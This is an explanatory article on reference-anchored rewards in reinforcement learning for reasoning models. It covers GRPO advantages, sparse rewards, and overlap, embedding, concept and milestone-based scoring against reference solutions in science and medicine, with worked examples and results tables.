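# Reference-anchored rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning models and their effect on exploration

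## What is a reference-anchored reward, and why use one on scientific problems?

A reference-anchored reward is a score used to train language models. It measures how well a model's attempt at a problem agrees with, or supports, an answer or worked solution stored in advance. Researchers use it in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind today's reasoning models. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking the final result. In physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, that check often gives the model little to learn from, and sometimes it can't be automated. Agreement with a stored solution gives a finer score, but a model rewarded for it may stop trying other solutions, or may come to sound like the stored one without getting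 the science right.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

The policy is the model being trained. It is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ over texts, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Given a question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The policy samples one token after another to produce a complete attempt, called a rollout, which usually consists of a reasoning trace followed by a final answer. The reward is a number assigned to the whole rollout. The most common kind is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

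Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, puts the update to the weights in one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that increases the probability of the sampled text $a$ in context $s$, and $\Psi$ is a score of how good that text was. The update makes the text more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

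Most of the experiments with reference-anchored rewards get $\Psi$ from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage, $A_i$. Suppose a group of four rollouts has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433 (with the population formula, as in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026)). The correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Training then pushes the policy towards the correct rollout and away from the other three.

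GRPO usually adds a KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of that model. Researchers call this copy the "reference model", but it is unrelated to a reference solution.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights to make each token of a given text more probable after the tokens before it. The policy makes no attempts of its own, and nothing is scored. In Lambert's formula, this means fixing $\Psi$ at 1 and using text from outside the policy. SFT can therefore teach a policy things it would never have written, but the policy gets no feedback on its own mistakes, and the outside text may suit it badly. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), fine-tuning directly on human-written solutions gave much weaker results than fine-tuning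 on reasoning the model wrote itself, guided by part of the human solution. The gap persisted after reinforcement learning.

The popular slogan that SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes is not enough to justify scoring attempts against a solution instead of training on it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the slogan to a 2025 experiment on synthetic tasks and argues that many later comparisons were confounded by differences in data, optimization and model strength. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), SFT generalized as well as reinforcement learning when it had a suitable data source and enough data.

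### When every attempt fails

If all four rollouts in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations guard against dividing by zero) and the reward doesn't change the policy. This is the sparse-reward problem, in which a nearly correct answer gets the same reward as nonsense.

How often it strikes depends on the policy's success rate $p$ on the question. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group holds both right and wrong rollouts as

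$$s(p; G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of eight is mixed more than 99 percent of the time when the success rate is one half, but only about 8 percent of the time when it is one in a hundred. Training logs support the formula. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 58.77 percent of 16,882 GRPO steps in *EP-GRPO* (2026) produced groups with identical rewards, and the share rose during training. Some of those groups must have been all correct, which probably explains part of the rise. On short programming tasks, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 74 percent of groups had no advantage to learn from.

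Rewards are also sparse within a rollout. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that an outcome reward comes only at the last token and is zero before it. A derivation with thirty sound steps and a sign error in the thirty-first earns 0 for every step.

One remedy is a score with more than two values. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose exact-match reward stayed at 0 for several hundred steps. The researchers switched to F1, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. By step 5 the average reward was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so learning could start.

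However, GRPO divides by that small standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward. Four wrong rollouts with overlap scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 get advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as one right answer and three wrong ones would get under a binary reward. A graded reward therefore almost always moves the policy, and does so at full strength whether or not the small difference in scores is meaningful.

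### Why science makes it worse

A correct scientific answer can often be written in many forms. *P1-VL* (2026), a model for physics olympiads, needed a language-model checker behind its symbolic-algebra checker because the answers are often long expressions that a rule fails to match. *CompassVerifier* (2025) reports that automatic checkers can reject a correct formula because of its notation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that even with plain numbers, language-model judges were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s when the stored answer was 3.5 m/s, so questions were rewritten to specify units and precision. Each wrongly rejected answer adds a zero reward to a group that may already have few successes.

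Some questions have more than one defensible answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. The stored answer to one question on metal fatigue assumes 10⁷ loading cycles, though 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. Of the 99 questions they examined closely, 16 had incorrect or unphysical stored answers. Different derivations can also reach the same answer, so *PhysElite* (2026), another olympiad benchmark, grades derivations without requiring them to follow the reference solution.

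An outcome reward can also make the opposite error and reward a right answer reached through bad physics. Yeadon and colleagues had three frontier models write 237 solutions, then labelled answers and reasoning separately. Of these, 130 were right and soundly argued, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a genuine mistake in the reasoning. An outcome reward would have reinforced those 24, roughly one in six of the correct answers. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example in which a model picks the right option in a question about magnets after mistaking a repelling pair for an attracting one.

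Multiple-choice questions invite this kind of luck. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance of picking the right option after flawed reasoning as

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{flawed}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is how strongly the policy prefers the right option for bad reasons, typically because the others look implausible. With four options and pure guessing, a group of eight rollouts contains both right and wrong answers about 90 percent of the time. The advantages then reward chance, even though the rewards no longer look sparse. The plausibility of the wrong options matters at least as much as their number. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions, the model scored 46.98 percent on a ten-option test if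 the wrong option was plausible and 39.87 percent if it was implausible.

Guessing may also explain why reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on science questions in one study. *SPEAR* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models with SFT on a stronger model's explanations and, separately, with GRPO on outcome rewards. GRPO did better for both models on school mathematics, but SFT did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The GPQA scores were 33.83 percent for SFT and 29.29 for GRPO with Llama-3-8B, and 41.41 and 37.37 with Qwen3-4B. These percentages match a test of 198 questions, which would make the gaps only nine and eight questions, so they are weak evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that the explanations carry domain knowledge that a right-or-wrong signal cannot convey. If so, a reward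 that draws on the explanation might bring some of that knowledge into reinforcement learning.

### Where an exact check works

Answers to some scientific problems can be checked exactly and with little computation. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model trained on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions. The model writes molecules as SMILES strings, which represent molecular structures as text, so chemistry software can inspect them. When a problem asks for a molecule with a given formula and functional group, any plausible molecule that meets both requirements earns the reward. The reward uses no reference solution and doesn't favour one qualifying answer over another.

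Other ether0 tasks do use a stored molecule to grade the answer. In one, the model must work out the structure of a natural compound from its formula and some background on the organism it came from. More than one structure can fit this information, so the team accepted any molecule with a structural similarity of at least 0.7 to the true one. For properties that no program predicts well, the team resorted to multiple-choice questions, which make up under 3 percent of the problems.

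Rewards were still sparse even with exact checking. DeepSeek-R1, the strong general model that supplied the initial reasoning traces, solved fewer than 1 percent of problems on many of the tasks. Narayanan and colleagues began with SFT on 14,021 of these traces, including ones with wrong answers, to get the policy started. During reinforcement learning, groups with identical rewards still made up as much as 90 percent of a batch, and the team kept a buffer of problems whose groups had recently received mixed rewards to sample from.

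### What counts as a reference-anchored reward

The term follows an August 2026 survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, which sorts rewards by the evidence behind them. Some rewards draw on the model's own confidence or on agreement among its samples, and others on events in an environment, such as whether a program passes its tests. "Reference-anchored signals" measure how a reasoning trace "supports or reconstructs an available target". The survey puts language-model judges under a separate heading, even judges that read a reference. But a judge given the solution also scores agreement with a stored reference, so a definition based on agreement covers it too. An exact match with an answer key is the limiting case, in which agreement is either 0 or 1.

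Here $q$ is the question, $z$ is the reasoning trace, $y$ is the final answer, $y^*$ is the reference answer, and $z^*$ is the working in a reference solution. A reward that only compares $y$ with $y^*$, by word overlap or through a judge, ignores the reasoning, so the same answer scores equally well whether the physics behind it is right or wrong.

A reward can instead compare $z$ with $z^*$. The comparison may use the wording, the order of the steps, or embeddings, which are vectors that an encoder model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings are close together. This gives partial credit to a derivation that goes wrong near the end. But it can also give a high score to an attempt with the wrong answer, or a low score to a valid derivation that takes a different route from $z^*$.

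The last possibility is to leave $z^*$ out and ask what the reasoning does for the reference answer:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q, z) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q)$$

The reward is the increase in the policy's own log-probability of the reference answer when it is conditioned on the trace. Some designs don't subtract the log-probability without the trace. The reward requires no worked solution, and the trace may take any route. However, the reward depends partly on the policy's own probabilities, so it can reflect errors the policy already has.

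References come from several places, and their quality varies. *MegaScience* (2025) includes 651,000 questions with reference answers, extracted from 12,800 university textbooks. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) used step-by-step explanations that tutors wrote for the Italian medical-school entrance examination. A stronger model is the cheapest source, and Li and colleagues took their references from DeepSeek-V3.2. It answers only 59.10 percent of GPQA questions correctly, so many of its worked solutions to questions that hard would lead to a wrong answer. A wrong reference answer makes an outcome reward unreliable on that one question, but a wrong worked solution can also teach the model the faulty steps behind the answer.

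### How to measure exploration

Exploration is the range of different solutions that a policy tries during training. GRPO can only reinforce what appears in a rollout, so even a good method gets no credit if the policy never samples it. Outcome rewards alone can already narrow this range. Whether reference-anchored rewards narrow it further depends a good deal on how it is measured.

Token entropy is the easiest to compute. At each position $t$ it measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

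$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where $o_{<t}$ is the text so far. An even choice between two tokens gives 0.69. The trouble is that it gives 0.69 whether the choice lies between "so" and "hence" or between conservation of energy and Newton's second law. High entropy can also be a sign of confusion: across six training objectives and two model sizes, failed rollouts had higher token entropy than successful ones in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026).

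A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. From $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, researchers estimate it with the formula in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026):

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With eight samples and two correct, pass@4 is 0.79. It stays at 0.79 whether the two correct samples use the same method or different ones. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, propose a count that does distinguish them. U@k is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among $k$ samples:

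$$U@k = \sum_s \left[ 1 - \binom{n-c_s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \right]$$

where $c_s$ is the number of correct samples that use strategy $s$. In the example U@4 is 0.79 if the two samples share a strategy and 1.0 if they don't. The difference shows up in practice. On a benchmark of database queries, Moussa and colleagues compared two training methods with almost the same pass@128, 74.8 and 73.7 percent, and found 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question for one and 6.2 for the other.

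A program can read the strategy off a database query's formal structure, but a derivation in prose has no such structure, and surface measures are poor substitutes. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematical solutions without changing the method. Measured by either word overlap or embeddings, the reworded pairs were farther apart than pairs that used different methods. Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model group the solutions by approach. It agreed with human labels on 85 percent of 80 pairs, about as well as could be expected given that the human annotators agreed with each other on only 80 percent. *DyJR* (2026), which uses the same kind of grouping, warns that the counts are sensitive to the judge's decisions and the number of samples.

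Counts of correct strategies also rise with accuracy, since a policy with more correct samples has more chances to show variety. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) controls for this by drawing exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each of two trained models, on the 441 of 500 mathematics problems where both had that many. This correction is only possible on problems that the policy can already solve. The measure of variety among correct solutions in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also needs at least two correct samples per problem, which a policy may not produce on the hard scientific questions that motivate reference-anchored rewards.

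## How well do word overlap and embeddings measure agreement with a reference?

The simplest reference-anchored rewards compare the text of an attempt with the reference, either by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings. Lee and colleagues' test gives reason for caution about both measures, since rewording a mathematical solution changed them more than switching to another method did. However, a reward can be useful without recognizing methods, as long as it ranks better attempts above worse ones often enough for training to improve the policy.

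### Scoring a sentence by hand

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts how many of an attempt's n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) also occur in the reference. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used it as a reward for language models. With the usual equal weights, the formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP}=\min\big(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\big)$$

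where $p_n$ is the share of the attempt's n-grams found in the reference, $c$ is the length of the attempt and $r$ is the length of the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, keeps a model from earning a high score with a few safe words.

ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the usual balanced score is

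$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{c+r}$$

Suppose the reference is "the enzyme lowers the activation energy of the reaction". One attempt changes a single word and states the opposite, while another is correct but worded differently. All three sentences have nine words, so the brevity penalty doesn't affect the scores.

| Attempt | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
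| "the enzyme raises the activation energy of the reaction" | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| "starting the reaction takes less energy with the enzyme" | 5/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 | 0.33 |

BLEU is the fourth root of the product of the four fractions, so it is zero if no n-grams of any one length match. Chang and colleagues smooth the counts to avoid this. Both measures give the false sentence a much higher score than the true one. In a GRPO group of these two attempts, the false one would get an advantage of +1 and the true one −1.

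Differences in length can lower an overlap score as much as differences in wording. *Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on medical questions. For one question, the reference was a twenty-word sentence giving the ratio of fetal to placental weight at term as about 6:1. The model answered "6:01", which the researchers regarded as accurate, but its BLEU score was 0.01 because the notation didn't match and the brevity penalty removed nearly all the remaining credit. When they trained on BLEU, the run collapsed once the policy stopped finding rollouts with higher rewards.

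They replaced BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and an exact-match score, and gave a reward of +1 if the average passed a threshold and −1 otherwise. Their 3-billion-parameter model reached an exact-match score of 69.8 with this reward, against 61.5 with ROUGE-L alone and 61.8 with exact match alone. These scores measure agreement with the reference wording, which the reward also measured, so they don't establish that the answers became medically better.

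Word overlap is still common in rewards for training medical models, usually alongside a measure of meaning. *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1, which count only single words, and combines that average with an embedding score. Its reference answers average about five tokens, so longer n-grams would have little to match. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) uses a similar combination for questions about medical images.

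### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The best case for word overlap comes from BLEUBERI, which tests how well models follow general instructions. Chang and colleagues took about 900 pairs of chatbot responses for which users had picked a winner, and checked how often the winner also had the higher BLEU score. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The trivial rule of always choosing the longer response agreed 65.1 percent of the time, about nine points less than BLEU.

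The choice of reference made a large difference. A single reference from a strong model gave over 72 percent agreement, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9 percent, which is worse than judging by length. References much longer than the responses also did poorly, probably because the many unmatched n-grams outweigh the informative ones. This is a problem for scientific references, since a full worked solution can be far longer or shorter than a good attempt.

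The team selected the 5,000 prompts out of 50,000 on which the base model had the lowest BLEU scores, and trained on them using GRPO with groups of eight. The table gives average scores over four instruction-following benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
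| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU comes close to the reward model while using a small fraction of the compute per score. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 35.3 with a random reward, so running GRPO doesn't by itself explain the gain. The last row shows that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the references, with the same number of steps, did better than training with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, because they optimize in different ways. Still, the experiment gives little reason to prefer a BLEU reward to SFT when good references are available.

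Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written each one. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the model trained with the reward model in 67.5 percent of cases, and the other did so in 52.5 percent. In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model did better on two of three question sets and tied on the third. Matching a good reference can evidently teach a model some facts and habits of presentation.

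None of this tests scientific reasoning. Most of the training prompts were writing tasks, and BLEU's agreement with human preferences was weak in mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look quite different. When the team required the model to write a reasoning trace before its answer and scored only the answer, the benchmark average fell from 45.3 to 38.6.

The result may not carry over to other starting models either. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used ROUGE-L as a GRPO reward on general questions and writing tasks. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 gave the 3-billion-parameter model 3.59 before this training and 3.37 after it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 3.21 to 2.62. Human raters, who compared only the larger models, scored the trained one slightly higher than the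 untrained one (3.31 against 3.21). The trained model often gave generic definitions when the prompt asked for something specific, such as sorting a list of technologies into categories.

A likely reason for the disagreement with BLEUBERI is that these models had already been trained to follow instructions. BLEUBERI started with base models or, for Llama, a lightly fine-tuned one, which had more to gain from copying the general form of a good answer. Choosing hard prompts may also have helped BLEUBERI, which gained much less from prompts on which the model already had a high BLEU score.

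### From words to embeddings

Embeddings are meant to solve the paraphrase problem. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the two texts:

$$\cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{gt}}) = \frac{v_{\text{gen}}\cdot v_{\text{gt}}}{\lVert v_{\text{gen}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{gt}}\rVert}$$

The vector $v_{\text{gen}}$ comes from the policy's text and $v_{\text{gt}}$ from the reference. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the encoder works well, the sentence about starting the reaction with less energy will have a vector close to the reference's, even though the two texts share few phrases.

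BERTScore, an older variant, embeds each token in its context and matches it with the most similar token in the other text. As a reward, it has done no better than word overlap. In BLEUBERI's smaller runs with five references, BERTScore and BLEU produced the same benchmark average, 44.2. Li, Chang and colleagues also trained with BERTScore, and GPT-4 again rated the result below the untrained model at both sizes. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model reconstructs a text from another model's internal activations. After training on preferences set by BERTScore, its reconstructions kept slightly less of the source's gist and detail. Preferences set by a language-model judge improved both, even though BERTScore fell.

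One remedy is to train the encoder to grade. Li, Chang and colleagues built PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model that takes the reference and the attempt together as input and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. With PrefBERT as the reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's GPT-4 score rose from 3.59 to 3.98. Unlike plain cosine similarity, PrefBERT needs rated examples for training, about 19,000 in this case.

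### An embedding reward for a medical entrance exam

The most relevant test of a plain cosine on scientific material is by Pappone and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model for the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Its questions cover biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and logic, and the references are the tutors' explanations. A 600-million-parameter encoder embeds each explanation, and the reward is

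$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{gt}}) - \cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{avg}})\big]$$

where $v_{\text{avg}}$ is the average embedding of a random set of texts from the dataset. If a generated explanation has a cosine of 0.85 with its reference and 0.65 with the average, the reward is 4 × (0.85 − 0.65) = 0.8.

The subtraction corrects for similarities that all the explanations share. They are in Italian, have the same format, and discuss exam science in a tutor's voice, so even an explanation of the wrong topic has a high cosine with the reference. If a second rollout also has a cosine of 0.85 with the reference but 0.75 with the average, its reward is only 0.4, because more of its similarity to the reference comes from these shared features.

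A simpler correction, subtracting the same constant from every cosine, would leave the advantages unchanged because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The second cosine does change them because it varies between rollouts. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the factor of 4 would cancel if this were the only reward. It has an effect here because the similarity score is added to three other rewards, and multiplying by 4 spreads it over roughly the range from 0 to 1.

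The other three rewards are 1 point for the exact right answer, 1 point for putting the explanation and answer in the required tags, and a bonus for including a reasoning trace. Suppose two rollouts earn full marks for format. One has the right answer and a similarity reward of 0.1, and the other has the wrong answer and a similarity reward of 0.8. They get 1.1 and 0.8 points on top of the format marks, so the rollout with the right answer still scores higher. In a group where every answer is wrong, though, training reinforces rollouts based on their similarity reward.

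Before reinforcement learning, the team continued the model's pre-training on 4 million tokens of textbooks and then fine-tuned it on questions with explanations. They ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with groups of six. In other runs, they replaced the embedding reward with ROUGE-L or a score from a language-model judge. The evaluation used questions on logic, mathematics and physics. Three language models compared pairs of anonymized explanations, and the team converted the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

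| Reward for the explanation | Elo | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1554 | 0.581 |
| Embedding plus ROUGE-L | 1542 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 | 0.580 |
| Language-model judge | 1481 | 0.580 |
| None (baseline model) | 1467 | 0.465 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 47-point lead means the judges would prefer the embedding-trained model's explanation to the ROUGE-trained model's about 57 percent of the time. They would prefer it to the baseline's about 62 percent of the time. This is a moderate advantage, and adding ROUGE-L to the embedding reward slightly reduced it.

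The three reinforcement-learning runs have practically identical accuracy, so the measured advantage of embeddings is limited to producing explanations that judges prefer. Equal accuracy would be expected if correctness depended mostly on the 1-point reward for the right answer, which all three runs share. Reinforcement learning may account for little of even the rise in accuracy from 0.465 to 0.58, because the earlier pre-training and fine-tuning also raised accuracy.

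The Elo ratings are also limited because all the judges were language models, which may have rewarded the tutors' style of presentation along with better science. Pappone and colleagues asked the judges to consider logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, but a single verdict can't show how much each quality counted. Blind ratings by physics or biology teachers, with reasoning errors counted separately, would be more informative.

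Embedding rewards can accompany higher accuracy. For questions about medical images, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, compared embeddings step by step instead of once for the whole explanation. Adding this score to an exact-match reward raised mean accuracy from 0.659 to 0.689 over six benchmarks, with gains on all six. The tasks, models and references all differ from those in the Italian study, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of comparing embeddings at each step.

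### Sharpening the cosine

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, removes the need for human references. A stronger "parent" model, GPT-4o-mini, answers each prompt once, and a small GPT-2 "child" earns

$$R = \big(\max(0, \cos(e_p, e_c))\big)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \ge 1$$

where $e_p$ and $e_c$ are the embeddings of the parent's and child's outputs. The exponent increases the gap between good and very good matches. With $\alpha = 1$, cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 earn 0.9 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 4$ they earn 0.66 and 0.41.

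Plashchinsky tried the embedding reward on five toy tasks, including naming the mixture of two colours, giving antonyms and copying a text. A binary reward stayed near zero throughout training, because GPT-2 almost never produced an exact match. The average embedding reward rose on every task, but it measures similarity, and the paper doesn't report how many outputs were correct. On the copying task the average reached 0.6 to 0.8. An exact copy earns 1, so at least a fifth of the outputs were not exact copies. The experiment therefore shows that a cosine reward gives a weak model a learning signal when exact matching gives none, but it doesn't show that the model learns to produce correct answers.

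Plashchinsky also acknowledges that the child can't systematically outperform its parent under this reward and will pick up the parent's errors. If the parent's explanation of a reaction is wrong, a correct explanation from the child may lose reward.

### Adding entailment and named concepts

A cosine may barely register the difference between "raises" and "lowers", since the rest of the sentence is the same. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, add two checks aimed at such errors. Their score for an output $o$ and a reference answer $y^*$ is

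$$S(o,y^*) = 0.6\,S_s + 0.4\,\big[0.7\,S_f + 0.3\,S_e\big]$$

$S_s$ is the cosine between sentence embeddings. $S_f$ comes from a model trained to recognize whether one text entails or contradicts another. $S_e$ is the overlap between the named entities in the two texts. Their weights in $S$ are 0.6, 0.28 and 0.12, respectively. The reward is +1 if $S$ exceeds a threshold, which rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during training, and −1 otherwise. If a contradiction sets $S_f$ to 0, $S$ can reach at most 0.72, with a perfect cosine and perfect entity overlap. An answer that the entailment model detects as contradictory could therefore just pass early in training, but not later.

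The threshold turns the graded score back into a binary one, which brings back the sparse-reward problem. This probably explains why training with this reward alone raised BLEU-1 on chest X-ray reports only from 0.116 to 0.118. The score reached 0.334 when Yan and colleagues also supplied the opening words of the reference answer early in training and gradually withdrew them. Full supervised fine-tuning reached 0.340 but damaged the model's general abilities much more. The researchers evaluated the reports by measuring how well they agreed with the reference text, so the results don't show whether the entailment check prevented clinical errors.

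Medicine also has a maintained dictionary of concepts, the Unified Medical Language System. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) uses software that links phrases to identifiers in this dictionary. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have the same identifier, while the blood thinners heparin and warfarin have different ones. The reward is twice the number of identifiers that the answer and the reference share, divided by the number in the answer plus the number in the reference. An answer with three identifiers that shares two of them with a four-identifier reference earns 4/7, or 0.57.

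The concept score handles synonyms better than word overlap does, and it distinguishes between drugs better than embeddings do. Before training, it had a rank correlation of 0.38 with exact-match correctness over 500 answers, compared with 0.31 for a small language-model judge that didn't see the reference. A mixture of the two scores, with a small penalty for repetition, reached 0.44.

Training a 3.8-billion-parameter model produced the following exact-match scores on medical exam questions. Both single-score versions kept the repetition penalty.

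| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.560 |
| GRPO, concept overlap | 0.592 |
| GRPO, judge | 0.667 |
| SFT | 0.680 |
| GRPO, concepts and judge | 0.700 |

With 500 test questions, neither the gain over SFT nor the gain over the judge alone is statistically significant. The judge may also be a weak baseline. According to the published formula, its reward depends on how certain the judge is about its rating and not on the rating itself, so an answer rated 0 out of 5 would earn as much as one rated 5 with equal certainty.

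Used alone, concept overlap did worse than its correlation with correctness would suggest. One reason is that the linking software misses about a third of the concepts in labelled clinical text, and incoherent answers early in training often contain no recognizable concepts. The other reason is inherent in the score, which ignores the relations between concepts, so an answer can name every right entity in a nonsensical order and still do well. The two sentences about the enzyme name the same enzyme, energy and reaction, so a score based only on those concepts is the same for both.

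## Can a reward follow the steps of a solution instead of its wording?

Most steps in a scientific argument state a relation, such as an enzyme lowering an energy or a reagent oxidizing an alcohol. Concept overlap ignores these relations. The order of the steps usually matters too. Some researchers therefore reduce both the attempt and the reference to lists of steps and compare the lists.

### Turning a solution into milestones

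Li and colleagues built SPEAR to do this with little compute. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solves every training question once in advance. During training, a 12-megabyte grammar parser finds the verbs in the teacher's solution and the policy's reasoning trace. If a verb has an object, the milestone is the verb's dictionary form plus the object, such as "oxidize alcohol". If it has only a subject, the parser uses the subject plus the verb. On scientific questions, repeated milestones count once, so restating a fact earns no extra reward. For mathematics, the milestones are formulas and variable assignments.

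This gives an ordered list $A_s$ for the policy (the student) and $A_t$ for the teacher. SPEAR applies the ROUGE-L formula to these lists, using their longest common subsequence (LCS) of milestones instead of words:

$$R_{\text{reason}} = \frac{2\,|\text{LCS}(A_s, A_t)|}{|A_s| + |A_t|}$$

This is an F1 score, so it combines the share of the student's milestones that match with the share of the teacher's milestones that the student reproduces. If the teacher has three milestones, a student that writes only the first scores 0.50, and a student that writes all three plus three irrelevant ones scores 0.67. A student that writes the right three in reverse order scores 0.33, because only one can count.

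The full reward is

$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}\,\big(R_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{reason}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer can earn up to 0.5, so a group of failed rollouts still produces a learning signal.

An earlier LCS reward, from *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025), needs no teacher. It scores a rollout higher for resembling correct rollouts and differing from incorrect ones. When every rollout fails, it can only favour difference from the other rollouts, whereas SPEAR can still reward similarity to the teacher's steps.

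### A worked example from chemistry

Li and colleagues illustrate SPEAR with a GPQA question that asks how many carbon atoms are in the final product of a three-step synthesis. Cinnamaldehyde, which has nine carbon atoms, reacts first with methylmagnesium bromide, which adds one. The product then reacts with an oxidizing agent and finally with a sulfur ylide, which adds another. The answer is therefore 11, and both teacher and student give it.

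| Teacher's milestone | Student's milestone | Match |
|---|---|---|
| add methyl group | add methyl group | yes |
| oxidize alcohol | oxidize alcohol | yes |
| add carbon unit | remove methylene unit | no |

Two of three milestones match, so $R_{\text{reason}}$ is 4/6, or 0.67, and the total reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.33.

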